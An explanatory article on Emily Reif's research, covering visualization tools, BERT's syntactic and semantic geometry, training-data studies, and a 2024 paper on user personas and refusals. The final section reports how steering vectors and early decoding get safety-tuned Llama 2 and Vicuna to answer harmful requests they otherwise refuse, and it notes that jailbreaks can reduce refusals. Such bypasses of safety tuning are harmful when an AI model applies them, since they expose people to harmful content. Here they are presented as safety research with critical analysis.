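# Emily Reif's research on language model geometry, latent misalignment and interactive tools

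## Who Emily Reif is and the ideas the work rests on

Emily Reif is a software engineer and researcher who builds interactive tools for examining machine learning models, mostly language models. Reif's publications, nearly all of them co-written, run from 2016 to 2026, and many come out of Google's People and AI Research (PAIR) team. Two of the papers study the inside of language models. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) is about how the model BERT arranges words and grammar in space, and *Who's asking?* (2024) is about why a model trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them.

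In an undated Google Research profile, *Emily Reif*, Reif describes the job as making tools that help "researchers, students, laypeople and other end users" understand the models now common in daily life. In its account of the team, *PAIR*, Google gives an engineering reason for such tools: people who build machine learning systems have to debug their data as well as their code, and training data is often opaque.

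The profile is probably out of date on Reif's employer, since it lists nothing after 2024. *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, December 2024) lists Reif's affiliation as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The most recent evidence is *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, April 2026), which lists all six authors at the University of Washington in Seattle. It gives no job title for Reif and does not show whether the Google job has ended.

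Reif's profile contains no position on AI risk or AI policy. The 2024 paper is relevant to safety, but it has six authors, and its experiment on how models come to answer harmful requests is compatible with almost any view of how dangerous AI is.

### The research programme

The *Emily Reif* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the papers up to April 2024. An early one presents the Embedding Projector (2016). An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word, an image or some other item inside a model. Such a list often has hundreds of entries, so nobody can picture it. The Projector reduces the lists to points in two or three dimensions, which a user can rotate to see which items lie close together. SMILY (2019) applies the same idea of closeness to medicine. A pathologist selects a region of a tissue image, and the program returns similar-looking regions from other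 images. A companion paper that year covers tools for doctors to use when this kind of algorithm makes mistakes.

The BERT paper, also from 2019, moved from displaying embeddings to measuring them, and reported traces of both grammar and word meaning in their arrangement. The Language Interpretability Tool (2020) is a browser-based workbench for investigating why a model made a given prediction. Reif then worked on Wordcraft, a story editor with a built-in language model, and on a method for rewriting text in any style from a plain-language instruction. She was also one of several dozen people who wrote the paper on PaLM (2022), a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

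From 2023, much of Reif's work concerns data. The largest of these studies is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney, Reif and colleagues, 2024). During pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns from a huge body of text that developers choose largely by rule of thumb. The team trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and varied the age of the text, the filters applied to it and the mix of sources.

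Training on old text hurt performance on newer test material, and further training did not repair the damage. Mixing sources such as books and web pages helped. Filtering out toxic text lowered the risk that the model would produce toxic text, but also lowered its scores on standard benchmarks. The team could not predict a filter's effect from the characteristics of the text it was applied to. The models were small even at the time (PaLM is 360 times larger), so the direction of the effects is probably more reliable than their magnitude.

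A second study, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023), tested the common assumption that a model does better on tasks whose text resembles its training text. It compared two large training collections with a range of benchmarks, using several measures of similarity. The assumption held for multilingual datasets. On the other benchmarks, similarity did not correlate with accuracy, and the measures did not agree with one another.

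If filters and similarity scores don't behave predictably, people have to look at the data themselves. Qian and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners at Google between November 2023 and January 2024, and all ten judged their data by scanning it in spreadsheets. One described reading the first ten examples "and then maybe some in the middle". All ten also named data quality as a challenge, but there was little agreement on what quality meant. An earlier survey by the same group, from the second quarter of 2023, found that 60.7% of 84 Google employees rarely or never used language models in development work. That figure is now dated, though the difficulty of defining good text seems less specific to that period.

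Several of Reif's tools give people a better way to examine text data than a spreadsheet. *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models* (Reif, Kahng and Petridis, 2023) presents LinguisticLens, which groups machine-written examples by wording, sentence structure and meaning, because such datasets contain repetition that is easy to miss. AutoHistograms (2024) uses a language model to identify and chart the kinds of things a dataset mentions, and LLM Comparator (2024) helps developers see where one model's answers are better than another's.

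The 2024 persona paper extended this interest in models' internals to safety. Its six authors reported that harmful content can remain inside a model whose output is safe, and that how the model represents its user affects whether that content appears in the output.

The 2026 paper again examines repetition in model outputs. Users tend to judge a model by one answer, although it is only one of many the model could have given. When Reif and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to invent a historical figure, most of the characters were named Elara. One researcher they interviewed had enlisted her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to catch rare behaviour.

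Their tool, GROVE, merges many answers to the same prompt into one graph, in which each answer is a path from left to right. It combines words from different answers into a single node if they match, or if an embedding model scores them as similar enough in context, unless doing so would create a loop. Common phrasing appears as a thick trunk and rare phrasing as side branches.

Crowdworkers compared the graph with a plain list of the same answers. They were right 12 percentage points more often with the graph when judging which of two sets was more varied. On questions of detail they did better with the list, by about 6 points for a single set of answers and 10 points for differences between two sets. The result in the graph's favour needs some care, partly because 11 of the 47 participants did not finish with both displays and were left out of the comparison. The researchers also counted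 the set generated at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choices are, as the more varied one. A higher temperature does not always produce more varied ideas. In their own example, a model asked for a Greek god or goddess returned Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and changed only the phrasing. The graph may therefore help people see variety of wording more than variety of ideas.

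In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work, so Reif's place in the author lists matters for credit. Several authors share first authorship of the BERT paper, which is why Reif appears first in the conference listing and second in the preprint.

| Work | Year | Reif's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding Projector | 2016 | 4th of 6 |
| SMILY | 2019 | 5th of 14 |
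| Geometry of BERT | 2019 | Equal first, of 7 |
| Language Interpretability Tool | 2020 | 10th of 11 |
| Wordcraft (conference paper) | 2022 | 3rd of 4 |
| Text style transfer | 2022 | 1st of 6 |
| LinguisticLens | 2023 | 1st of 3 |
| *Data Similarity is Not Enough* | 2023 | 2nd of 3 |
| AutoHistograms | 2024 | 1st of 4 |
| LLM Comparator | 2024 | 6th of 10 |
| *A Pretrainer's Guide* | 2024 | 3rd of 11 |
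| *Who's asking?* (personas) | 2024 | 4th of 6 |
| GROVE | 2026 | 1st of 6 |

### Embeddings, layers and attention

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting embedding for each one. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token. Two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that

- river = (3, 0)
- loan = (0, 3)
- bank = (2, 2)

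Here the first number has roughly to do with water and the second with money. (Real coordinates seldom have such tidy meanings.)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For "river" and "bank" this gives (3 × 2 + 0 × 2) / (3 × 2.83), or about 0.71. "Loan" and "bank" also score 0.71, while "river" and "loan" score 0. Scores range from 1 for the same direction to -1 for opposite directions. Length makes no difference, so doubling every number in "river" would not change its scores.

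So far "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, exactly halfway between its two meanings. The model's layers separate the two meanings. Each layer is a stage that transforms the embeddings (the smaller BERT has 12), and within it, attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. If "bank" in the phrase "river bank" gives half its attention weight to itself and half to "river", its new embedding is the average of (2, 2) and (3, 0), which is (2.5, 1). In "bank loan" the same step gives (1, 2.5). These are context embeddings, which represent a word as it occurs in a particular phrase. The cosine similarity of "bank" to "river" has risen to 0.93 in the first phrase and fallen to 0.37 in the second.

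In a real model nobody picks the weights by hand. The layer multiplies each token's embedding by three matrices, learned in training, to get a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i puts on token j is

w(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i may look at. A query and a key that point the same way produce a large weight, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The layer then sums the values in these proportions, adds the result to the token's old embedding and passes it through a small neural network. Several sets of matrices work side by side, and researchers call each set an attention head. The numbers a model holds at any stage between input and output are its hidden representations.

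### What a probe can tell

Hidden representations have no labels, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or linear map that predicts some property from them, while the model itself stays fixed. In the toy example, a probe for the meaning of "bank" could subtract the second number from the first. The result is 1.5 for "river bank" and -1.5 for "bank loan", so its sign gives the meaning. Researchers fit a real probe's weights to labelled sentences, then test it on sentences not used in training.

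A good score shows that a simple rule can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. A complicated probe is harder to interpret because it may have learned to do the task itself from the labels, so researchers prefer simple probes and check them against a baseline such as randomised embeddings. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene by changing the hidden representation and seeing whether the output changes. The BERT paper relies mostly on measurement, while the persona paper also intervenes by adding and subtracting directions called steering vectors.

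### BERT, chat models and safety tuning

Google released BERT in 2018. Training hides some of the tokens in a passage and adjusts the model to predict them from the words on both sides, so BERT can use the whole sentence to represent each token. It is useful for classifying and searching text, but it does not hold conversations.

A chat model learns to predict the next token, and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "bank loan", the embedding of "bank" gets nothing from "loan" because "loan" comes later. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The choice usually involves chance, which is why GROVE has many different answers to work with. The two kinds of model share embeddings, layers and attention, so methods for studying one often work on the other, but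 the findings may not carry over because the training and the direction of reading differ.

A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a request for instructions to do harm. Safety tuning trains it further to refuse such requests. Developers typically show the model examples of good refusals, then have it write its own answers and reward the ones that human or automated raters prefer. Both steps adjust the model's parameters until a refusal becomes the likely reply to a harmful request.

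Safety tuning works differently from the filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide*, which remove text before the model can learn from it. It comes after that learning and usually scores only what the model writes, so a model can get a perfect score for refusing while still holding the harmful knowledge. The persona paper examines the hidden representations of safety-tuned models for that knowledge, and its abstract on the Google Research profile reports that it could be extracted by decoding from earlier layers.

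## How BERT represents grammar and word meaning in space

A dependency parse is a tree that links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is the subject of "was", so they are one step apart in the tree. "Store" is four steps from "was", even though it comes right before it in the sentence. BERT is trained without these trees, but Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, approximately recovered them from the positions of its context embeddings.

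### The structural probe

Their structural probe is a single matrix, B, that multiplies every context embedding. Its estimate of the tree distance between words i and j is

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where h_i and h_j are the two embeddings. This is the squared length of the gap between them after the multiplication. Training adjusts B until the estimates come as close as possible to the true distances in a large set of parsed sentences. To get a tree for a new sentence, the researchers compute the estimate for every pair of words and join the words by the shortest network of links that connects them all.

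On the larger version of BERT, the best probe found 82.5% of the links in its test sentences, according to the survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020). ELMo, an older model with a different design, reached 77.0%. Both scores ignore which of two linked words depends on the other. The probe could not find the trees in embeddings that ignore context, which is evidence that it had not simply learned to parse by itself. Researchers still use the probe. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) applies it to two generative models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, to check whether feeding them parse trees changes their internal geometry.

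In a blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt reports that squared distance performed considerably better than plain distance, but the reason was unclear. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*.

### Why squared distance suits a tree

A tree with a root R and three children, X, Y and Z, can't be laid out so that straight-line distances match the number of steps between nodes. Each child is 1 step from the root and 2 steps from the other children. If X and Y are 2 apart and R is 1 from each, R must lie exactly halfway between them on a straight line. The same goes for X and Z. But then Y and Z are at the same point, when they should be 2 apart. Any tree that branches contains this shape, so only simple chains avoid the problem.

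Squared distances have no such trouble. Put the four nodes at

- R = (0, 0, 0)
- X = (1, 0, 0)
- Y = (0, 1, 0)
- Z = (0, 0, 1)

The squared distance from R to X is 1, and from X to Y it is 1² + 1² = 2. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding, and they proved that every tree has one. They give each link in the tree a unit vector perpendicular to all the others and put the root at 0. The position of any other node is the sum of the vectors for the links between it and the root. Subtracting one node's position from another's cancels the vectors for any links their routes to the root share, which leaves one vector (plus or minus) for each link on the path between them. If the path has m links, the squared distance is m by Pythagoras' theorem, because the m remaining vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1. A tree with n nodes needs n − 1 dimensions, so a 30-word sentence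 needs 29, and the larger BERT has 1,024.

Two is also the smallest exponent that works for every tree. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, any two children in a star would have to be 2^(2/3), or about 1.587, apart. This is possible with four children, but with five, some pair is always at most √2.5, or about 1.581, apart. Exponents above 2 also work, but Reif and her coauthors know of no simple way to picture the result.

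Exactly perpendicular links are a lot to expect of a trained network. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions, however, are nearly perpendicular anyway. Suppose each link gets a random vector in d dimensions whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The gap between two nodes m links apart is a sum of m such vectors, some with a minus sign, which makes no difference to the distribution. Each entry of the gap then has variance m/d, and the squared length is m/d times the sum of the squares of d standard Gaussians. That sum has mean d and variance 2d, so the squared distance has

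- mean (m/d) × d = m
- variance (m/d)² × 2d = 2m²/d
- standard deviation m√(2/d)

The preprint gives the standard deviation as √(m/2k), which leaves k undefined and does not follow from the paper's set-up. The version in the conference proceedings ends before this theorem, so it contains no correction. With the right formula, the typical error in 1,024 dimensions is about 4% of the tree distance.

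A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, objected that the proof covers one tree at a time, whereas one matrix B has to work for all sentences. The random version partly addresses this. PAIR explains in a note on the paper that placing a word requires only its parent's position and a random vector of its own, so a simple local process could build the whole tree. It is still unknown whether BERT does anything like this.

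BERT's embeddings also depart systematically from the ideal. The average squared length of a link should be 1, but it ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others. Coenen and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT's version of syntax has a quantitative aspect that plain parse trees lack. PAIR also allows that the differences may simply reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence.

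### Direction as well as distance

Distance alone doesn't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained a "polar" probe that uses distance to represent whether two words are linked and direction to represent how they are linked. Links of the same type, such as subject to verb, should point the same way, and links of different types should be perpendicular. The polar probe scored 95% on a measure of how well direction separates the types, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 50% for guessing. A polar probe on a model with random parameters also scored 50%, so the pattern comes from the model's training.

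The polar probe also worked on two generative models, though less well. It got the link, its direction and its type all correct for 70.2% of links in the larger BERT, 62.9% in Llama 2 and 60.6% in Mistral. The probe may do better on BERT because BERT reads the words on both sides of each word.

The polar and Pythagorean pictures cannot both be exactly right. In "The cat chases the mouse", the two links from a noun to "the" have the same type. If they point the same way, they cancel, and the squared distance between the two occurrences of "the" falls from 4 to 2. Linked words are still the closest pairs, so the tree can still be recovered. The polar probe found as many correct links as the structural one. BERT's layout probably approximates both patterns.

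Some researchers prefer to represent trees in hyperbolic space, a curved space with so much room far from its centre that large trees fit into a few dimensions. Chen and colleagues built a hyperbolic version of the structural probe in 2021. The Pythagorean result makes hyperbolic space less necessary for sentences, since sentence trees are small and BERT has hundreds of dimensions. The case for it is stronger for very large hierarchies.

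### Grammar in the attention weights

Attention is another natural place to look for grammar because it consists of weights between pairs of words. Coenen and colleagues took sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. For each pair of words, they put the weights from all 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT into one list, then trained linear classifiers on these lists.

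The first classifier predicted whether two words were grammatically linked, with 85.8% accuracy on data where half the pairs were linked. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this number is hard to judge without a comparison against other features. The criticism seems fair, because linked words are often neighbours, and a rule based only on how far apart the words are in the sentence would probably score well above 50%. The published paper has no such baseline.

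The second classifier named the type of link, out of 30, with 71.9% accuracy. Always guessing the most common type would give about 12%, so this result is harder to dismiss. Results varied widely by type, however. The classifier found 97% of the objects of prepositions and 95% of the determiners (words like "the"), but only 8% of the auxiliary verbs and 1% of the clauses that follow a preposition. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the classifier found 86% of the possessive endings even though the test set had only 1,449 of them, compared with 6,914 auxiliaries.

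In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to check whether a probe has merely learned the task from its labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its nearly identical accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes the check. Coenen and colleagues ran no control tasks, but their attention probes are linear and receive no embeddings, so they have less scope to memorise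 words.

### Word senses

To study word meaning, the team built a tool that takes a word, collects 1,000 sentences containing it from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and plots the word's context embeddings in two dimensions. The embeddings of "die" formed clear clusters for three of its meanings. Within one cluster, the points also seemed to be ordered by how many people died.

A picture of one word is weak evidence, so Reif and colleagues measured how well BERT's embeddings separate word senses, using a deliberately simple classifier. It averages the embeddings of each sense in a labelled training set and assigns a new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo using the same method and 64.8 for always choosing a word's most frequent sense. This was a narrow record in 2019, but the more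 lasting result is that such a simple method worked.

The researchers then trained a matrix to pull together embeddings of the same sense and push apart those of different senses. They varied how many dimensions the matrix kept and compared it with a random matrix of the same shape.

| Dimensions kept | Trained probe, accuracy (%) | Random probe, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 71.26 | 70.74 |
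| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 |

The trained probe scores almost as well with only 128 dimensions, and the paper takes this as evidence that word sense occupies a smaller subspace. But a random choice of 128 dimensions also lowers the score only slightly, because random projections roughly preserve distances. The gap between the trained and random probes is better evidence, since it widens from about half a point to more than four as the number of dimensions falls.

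If context moves an embedding, then misleading context should move it the wrong way. The team took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the separate sentences, 2.43% of the words lay closer to the average for the wrong sense. In the joined ones, 8.23% did. (These rates look low next to the classifier's because there were only two senses to choose from, and each average apparently included the sentence under test.)

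Coenen and colleagues concluded that words "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". But adding a random sentence did not have the same effect in their control, which suggests a narrower conclusion. The harmful effect seems to come from the second use of the same word, perhaps because the two occurrences attend to each other.

### Separate subspaces for grammar and meaning

Position therefore seems to encode both grammar and meaning, and the paper conjectures that each has its own set of directions within the same vector. Besides the table above, the evidence is a comparison of the word-sense matrix with the structural probe. If two matrices pick out perpendicular directions, their product is zero. The product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions, fell to zero faster than those of either matrix alone.

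This is weaker than it looks. If a matrix has singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1, its product with its own transpose has singular values 1, 0.25 and 0.01. The product's values fall faster even though both factors read exactly the same directions. A comparison with randomly rotated probes would have been more informative. One NeurIPS reviewer also thought there was little evidence for the conjecture. The reviewers disagreed about the paper as a whole, and NeurIPS accepted it because one of them backed it enthusiastically.

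*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the idea more support. Researchers removed either the average pattern for a grammatical template or the average pattern for a meaning from sentence representations. Removing the grammatical pattern mainly hurt a probe for grammar, and it improved paraphrase matching by roughly 5%. Removing the meaning pattern mainly hurt paraphrase matching. This is evidence that grammar and meaning are partly separate in whole sentences, which is slightly different from having separate subspaces for single words. Information also doesn't have to sit in a flat subspace. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes curved shapes inside models, such as a circle formed by the days of the week.

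### How one dataset can mislead

Two years after the BERT paper, Reif and most of the same team published a warning about this kind of research, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They tried to find out what single neurons in BERT's last layer respond to. The usual method is to run many sentences through the model and read the ones that activate a neuron most.

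The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. The top Wikipedia passages were historical statements that began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described characters pulling out documents and business cards. Each dataset alone would have supported a confident but different interpretation of the neuron.

To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences from four datasets without knowing whether the sentences were random or the highest-scoring ones along some direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets.

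Much of this is due to the geometry of the space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one small neighbourhood, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction is meaningful. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

The paper leaves open the possibility that directions are meaningful, and it distinguishes three kinds of concept. Global concepts grow more common along a direction anywhere in the space, while dataset-level concepts do so only in the region one dataset occupies. Local concepts are clusters with no direction. The team tested whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs. It held in all four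 datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The "die" clusters look like local concepts, so the illusion casts little doubt on them. The scale within one cluster is more doubtful, because it comes from one word in one source of text. The tree geometry has since passed a test on a second source. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on the Penn Treebank and got comparable scores on sentences generated from templates, although these were also in English.

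### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a probe as giving an upper bound on the information a model could be using. Agarwal, Manning and colleagues mainly found that this bound can be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models, with up to 8 billion parameters each, and tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

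None of the probes significantly predicted overall performance. Even on difficult cases of subject–verb agreement, the probe's success in linking subject and verb matched the model's success in choosing the right sentence only about 40% to 60% of the time. This does not prove that the models ignore the trees, because the study compares only 32 models with one another, and a tree that a linear probe recovers poorly may still be available to the model in another form.

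Changing the representation tests more directly whether BERT uses the information in it. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed only the information in BERT's representations about where a relative clause begins and ends. BERT's word predictions then changed in ways that fit the rules of English. Whether BERT uses syntactic information can also depend on later training. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance* (2022) reports that in earlier experiments, altering the syntax in a pretrained BERT changed its outputs, but a BERT further trained on question answering did not behave the same way.

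Results for generative models are just as uneven. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identifies the units in each model that respond most consistently to a grammatical phenomenon and disables them. This lowered accuracy on grammar tests by 20.91% in Gemma and 12.72% in Mistral, but only 0.76% in DeepSeek.

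## How a model's picture of its user affects what it withholds

Changing a model's hidden representations can also help explain why it refuses some harmful requests and answers others. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) changed how a model represents the user persona, its picture of the person it is talking to. They report that a safety-tuned model's willingness to give harmful information depends heavily on that picture, though this does not by itself show that a chatbot will help anyone who seems nice.

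Telling the model good things about the user mostly had no effect on how often it refused, and telling it bad things made it refuse more. The large increases in how often it answered came from steering vectors, which require access to the model's internals, so someone using a chatbot on a website can't apply them.

### Setting the persona

The main model was Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-tuned model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers held out 100 test requests on subjects such as fraud, cyberattacks, hate speech and misinformation. These were less blatant versions of requests from a public collection, because the model refused all the originals. About a tenth were harmless after the rewording, and the researchers kept them as a control.

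Four of the personas were pro-social (curious, altruistic, power-avoidant and law-abiding) and four were their opposites (close-minded, selfish, power-seeking and unlawful). Others specified the user's religion, ethnicity, gender or politics. The baseline persona was someone who prefers coffee to tea, a preference that should not affect how the model responds to a request about fraud.

The team set each persona either by putting about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity", before the request or by using a steering vector. To make the vector, they turned each statement into a yes-or-no question, recorded the model's hidden representations for "yes" and for "no", and averaged the differences. Adding the vector at one layer should make the model more likely to see the user as having that persona, and subtracting it should make this less likely. To check this,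 they asked the model whether it was true that the user had the trait, and adding the vector generally made "true" a more likely answer.

A second language model graded the answers. It counted an answer as a response if the answer began to fulfil the request or showed willingness to do so. With no persona, the response rate was 39%.

### What text did and what steering did

The appendix of the paper gives these response rates, in per cent:

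| Persona or instruction | Text in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Power-avoidant | 39 | 41 | 35 |
| Law-abiding | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| Close-minded | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Selfish | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Power-seeking | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| Unlawful | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Coffee drinker | 42 | 45 | 40 |
| Refuse requests | 25 | 32 | 42 |
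| Fulfil requests | 38 | 39 | 33 |

Among the pro-social personas, only the "curious" text raised the response rate significantly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues speculate that the model is more sceptical of people who claim virtues than of people who admit to vices. The results for harmless requests complicate this explanation. The model answered only about 30% of them with the "unlawful" text and about 10% with text describing the user as a man, though being a man is neither a virtue nor a vice. These rates are rough because there were only nine or ten such requests. The amount of text doesn't explain the refusals either, since the coffee drinker's statements left the overall response rate close to the baseline.

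Steering had larger effects. Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised the response rate from 39% to 52% (53% in the appendix), a relative gain of about 35%. Subtracting the refusal vector raised it to only 42%, a relative gain of 7.7%. The model still answered nearly all harmless requests under most steering vectors, but adding the "selfish" vector cut this to about 70%.

Adding the pro-social vectors, however, left the rate between 38% and 41%, and the altruistic vector gave 38% whether the team added or subtracted it. Adding the coffee drinker's vector had a larger effect. The model did answer more often with the altruistic vector added than with the selfish one (38% against 23%), but almost all of that difference came from the selfish vector. Creating a good impression of the user does not seem to matter, unlike removing a bad one.

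Some demographic vectors also had an effect. With harmless requests excluded, the baseline was about 30%. Adding the vector for a Donald Trump supporter lowered this to about 20%, and subtracting the vector raised it to about 50%. The vectors for men and non-binary people had little effect.

With 100 requests, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gains from subtracting "refusal" and from adding "coffee drinker" could both be noise. The 14-point gain is less likely to be noise, but it is probably somewhat inflated because it is the largest of several dozen results and the team chose the layer where steering worked best. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists small datasets among the problems that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

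### Harmful content behind a safe answer

One explanation for these results is latent misalignment, the paper's term for harmful content that remains in a model after safety tuning. To look for it, the researchers used early decoding, which produces a token directly from the hidden representation at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. They tried this at a range of layers and counted a request as answered if any of them led to a harmful answer. By this measure, the model answered 56% of requests, compared with 39% for normal output.

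The best single layer reached only 40%, so the gain comes from different requests succeeding at different layers. The team concluded that each layer's safeguards catch different requests. But the total also gives every request 13 chances to succeed. If early decoding revealed nothing, and the automatic rater wrongly passed 2.5% of refusals independently at each layer, about 28% of the 61 refused requests would still pass at least once, raising the total from 39% to 56%. This is only an illustration, because real errors would not be independent, but it shows that even a low error rate can raise the total substantially. A comparison with 13 ordinary answers to each request would have been fairer.

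Better evidence comes from a separate experiment with human raters. The team applied early decoding to 169 requests that Llama 2 had refused and 157 that Vicuna, another chat model, had refused. Three people rated each answer. Harmful answers became more common, especially from Vicuna, and so did incoherent ones.

This makes it fairly clear that a model can refuse to give content it has. It is less clear where that content is stored, because early decoding replaces only the first token of the answer and the whole model generates the rest. A different first token may be enough to avoid the refusal, and the harmful content could then come from the model's ordinary computation rather than from the intermediate layer.

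Persona steering, by contrast, seems to affect much the same requests whichever layer the team applies it to. Counting a request as answered if steering worked at any layer raised response rates by only 4% on average over the best single layer. This led the team to ask whether steering changes how the model interprets a request.

### Kinder motives

They looked for an answer with a Patchscope, a method from the earlier paper *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). A Patchscope copies a hidden representation from one run of a model into a placeholder in a different prompt, which is written so that the model's continuation describes the representation in words.

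*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive PAIR article that Reif co-wrote, demonstrates the method. In one example, the source text is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the second prompt is a list of names with descriptions, ending in the placeholder. Repeating the copy from every layer shows by which layer the model has identified Diana as the princess rather than the Roman goddess. Names like this are usually resolved in the first half of a 40-layer model.

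Unlike a probe, a Patchscope needs no labelled training data. It was more accurate than probes in early layers on seven of eight tasks, but probes did better in some later layers on four. The Patchscopes paper notes that there are no general guidelines yet for designing a Patchscope, so much depends on the researcher's judgement.

In the persona study, the researchers first steered the neutral phrase "They are likely to" and had the model describe what "they" would do. Subtracting the selfish vector produced answers such as "ask for your consent", while adding it produced answers such as "try to sell you something". With harmful requests, subtracting the vector likewise led the model to describe the user's motives as more innocent. When one request asked about selling products similar to well-known brands without infringing trademarks, the model described someone who wanted to avoid plagiarism.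 That interpretation seems fair, so the kinder interpretations were not all mistakes.

The team also had the model complete a sentence about whether the user's motives were good or bad, and compared the probabilities of the two words. The probability of "good" relative to "bad" was higher when they subtracted the selfish vector than when they added it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises some doubt about how much descriptions like these reveal. It tested Patchscopes on six sets of factual questions. With Llama 3, the Patchscope averaged 38% accuracy, while the same model given only the original text averaged 64%. In other tests, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew rather than what was in the model under study.

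This criticism applies less to the persona experiment, which keeps the text fixed and changes only the vector, so any change in the description must come from the vector. But the researchers made that vector from statements about selfishness, and the Patchscope's description may simply repeat their content. Showing that the model answers because it attributes kinder motives to the user would take a further intervention, such as restoring the unkind interpretation while leaving the rest of the steering in place.

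Zhao and colleagues made that kind of test more practical in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They found one direction for whether a model judges a request harmful and another for whether it refuses. Steering along the refusal direction changed whether the model refused without changing its judgement of harm, and some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety tuning) also reduced refusals without changing that judgement. If persona steering works by leading the model to assume the user has kinder motives, it should weaken the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal.

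### Persona vectors and refusal vectors

The paper's remaining explanation is geometric. At the layer where steering worked best, the persona vectors that raised the response rate most when subtracted tended to point in a similar direction to the refusal vector. The cosine similarity was 0.88 for "selfish", 0.76 for "power-seeking" and 0.74 for "unlawful", compared with an average of 0.59. The team concludes that a persona vector's geometry can predict its effect on refusal.

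This can't be the whole explanation. The refusal vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, so subtracting it should have had the largest effect, but "selfish" had more than four times the effect. "Unlawful" also had a larger effect than "power-seeking" despite its slightly lower similarity.

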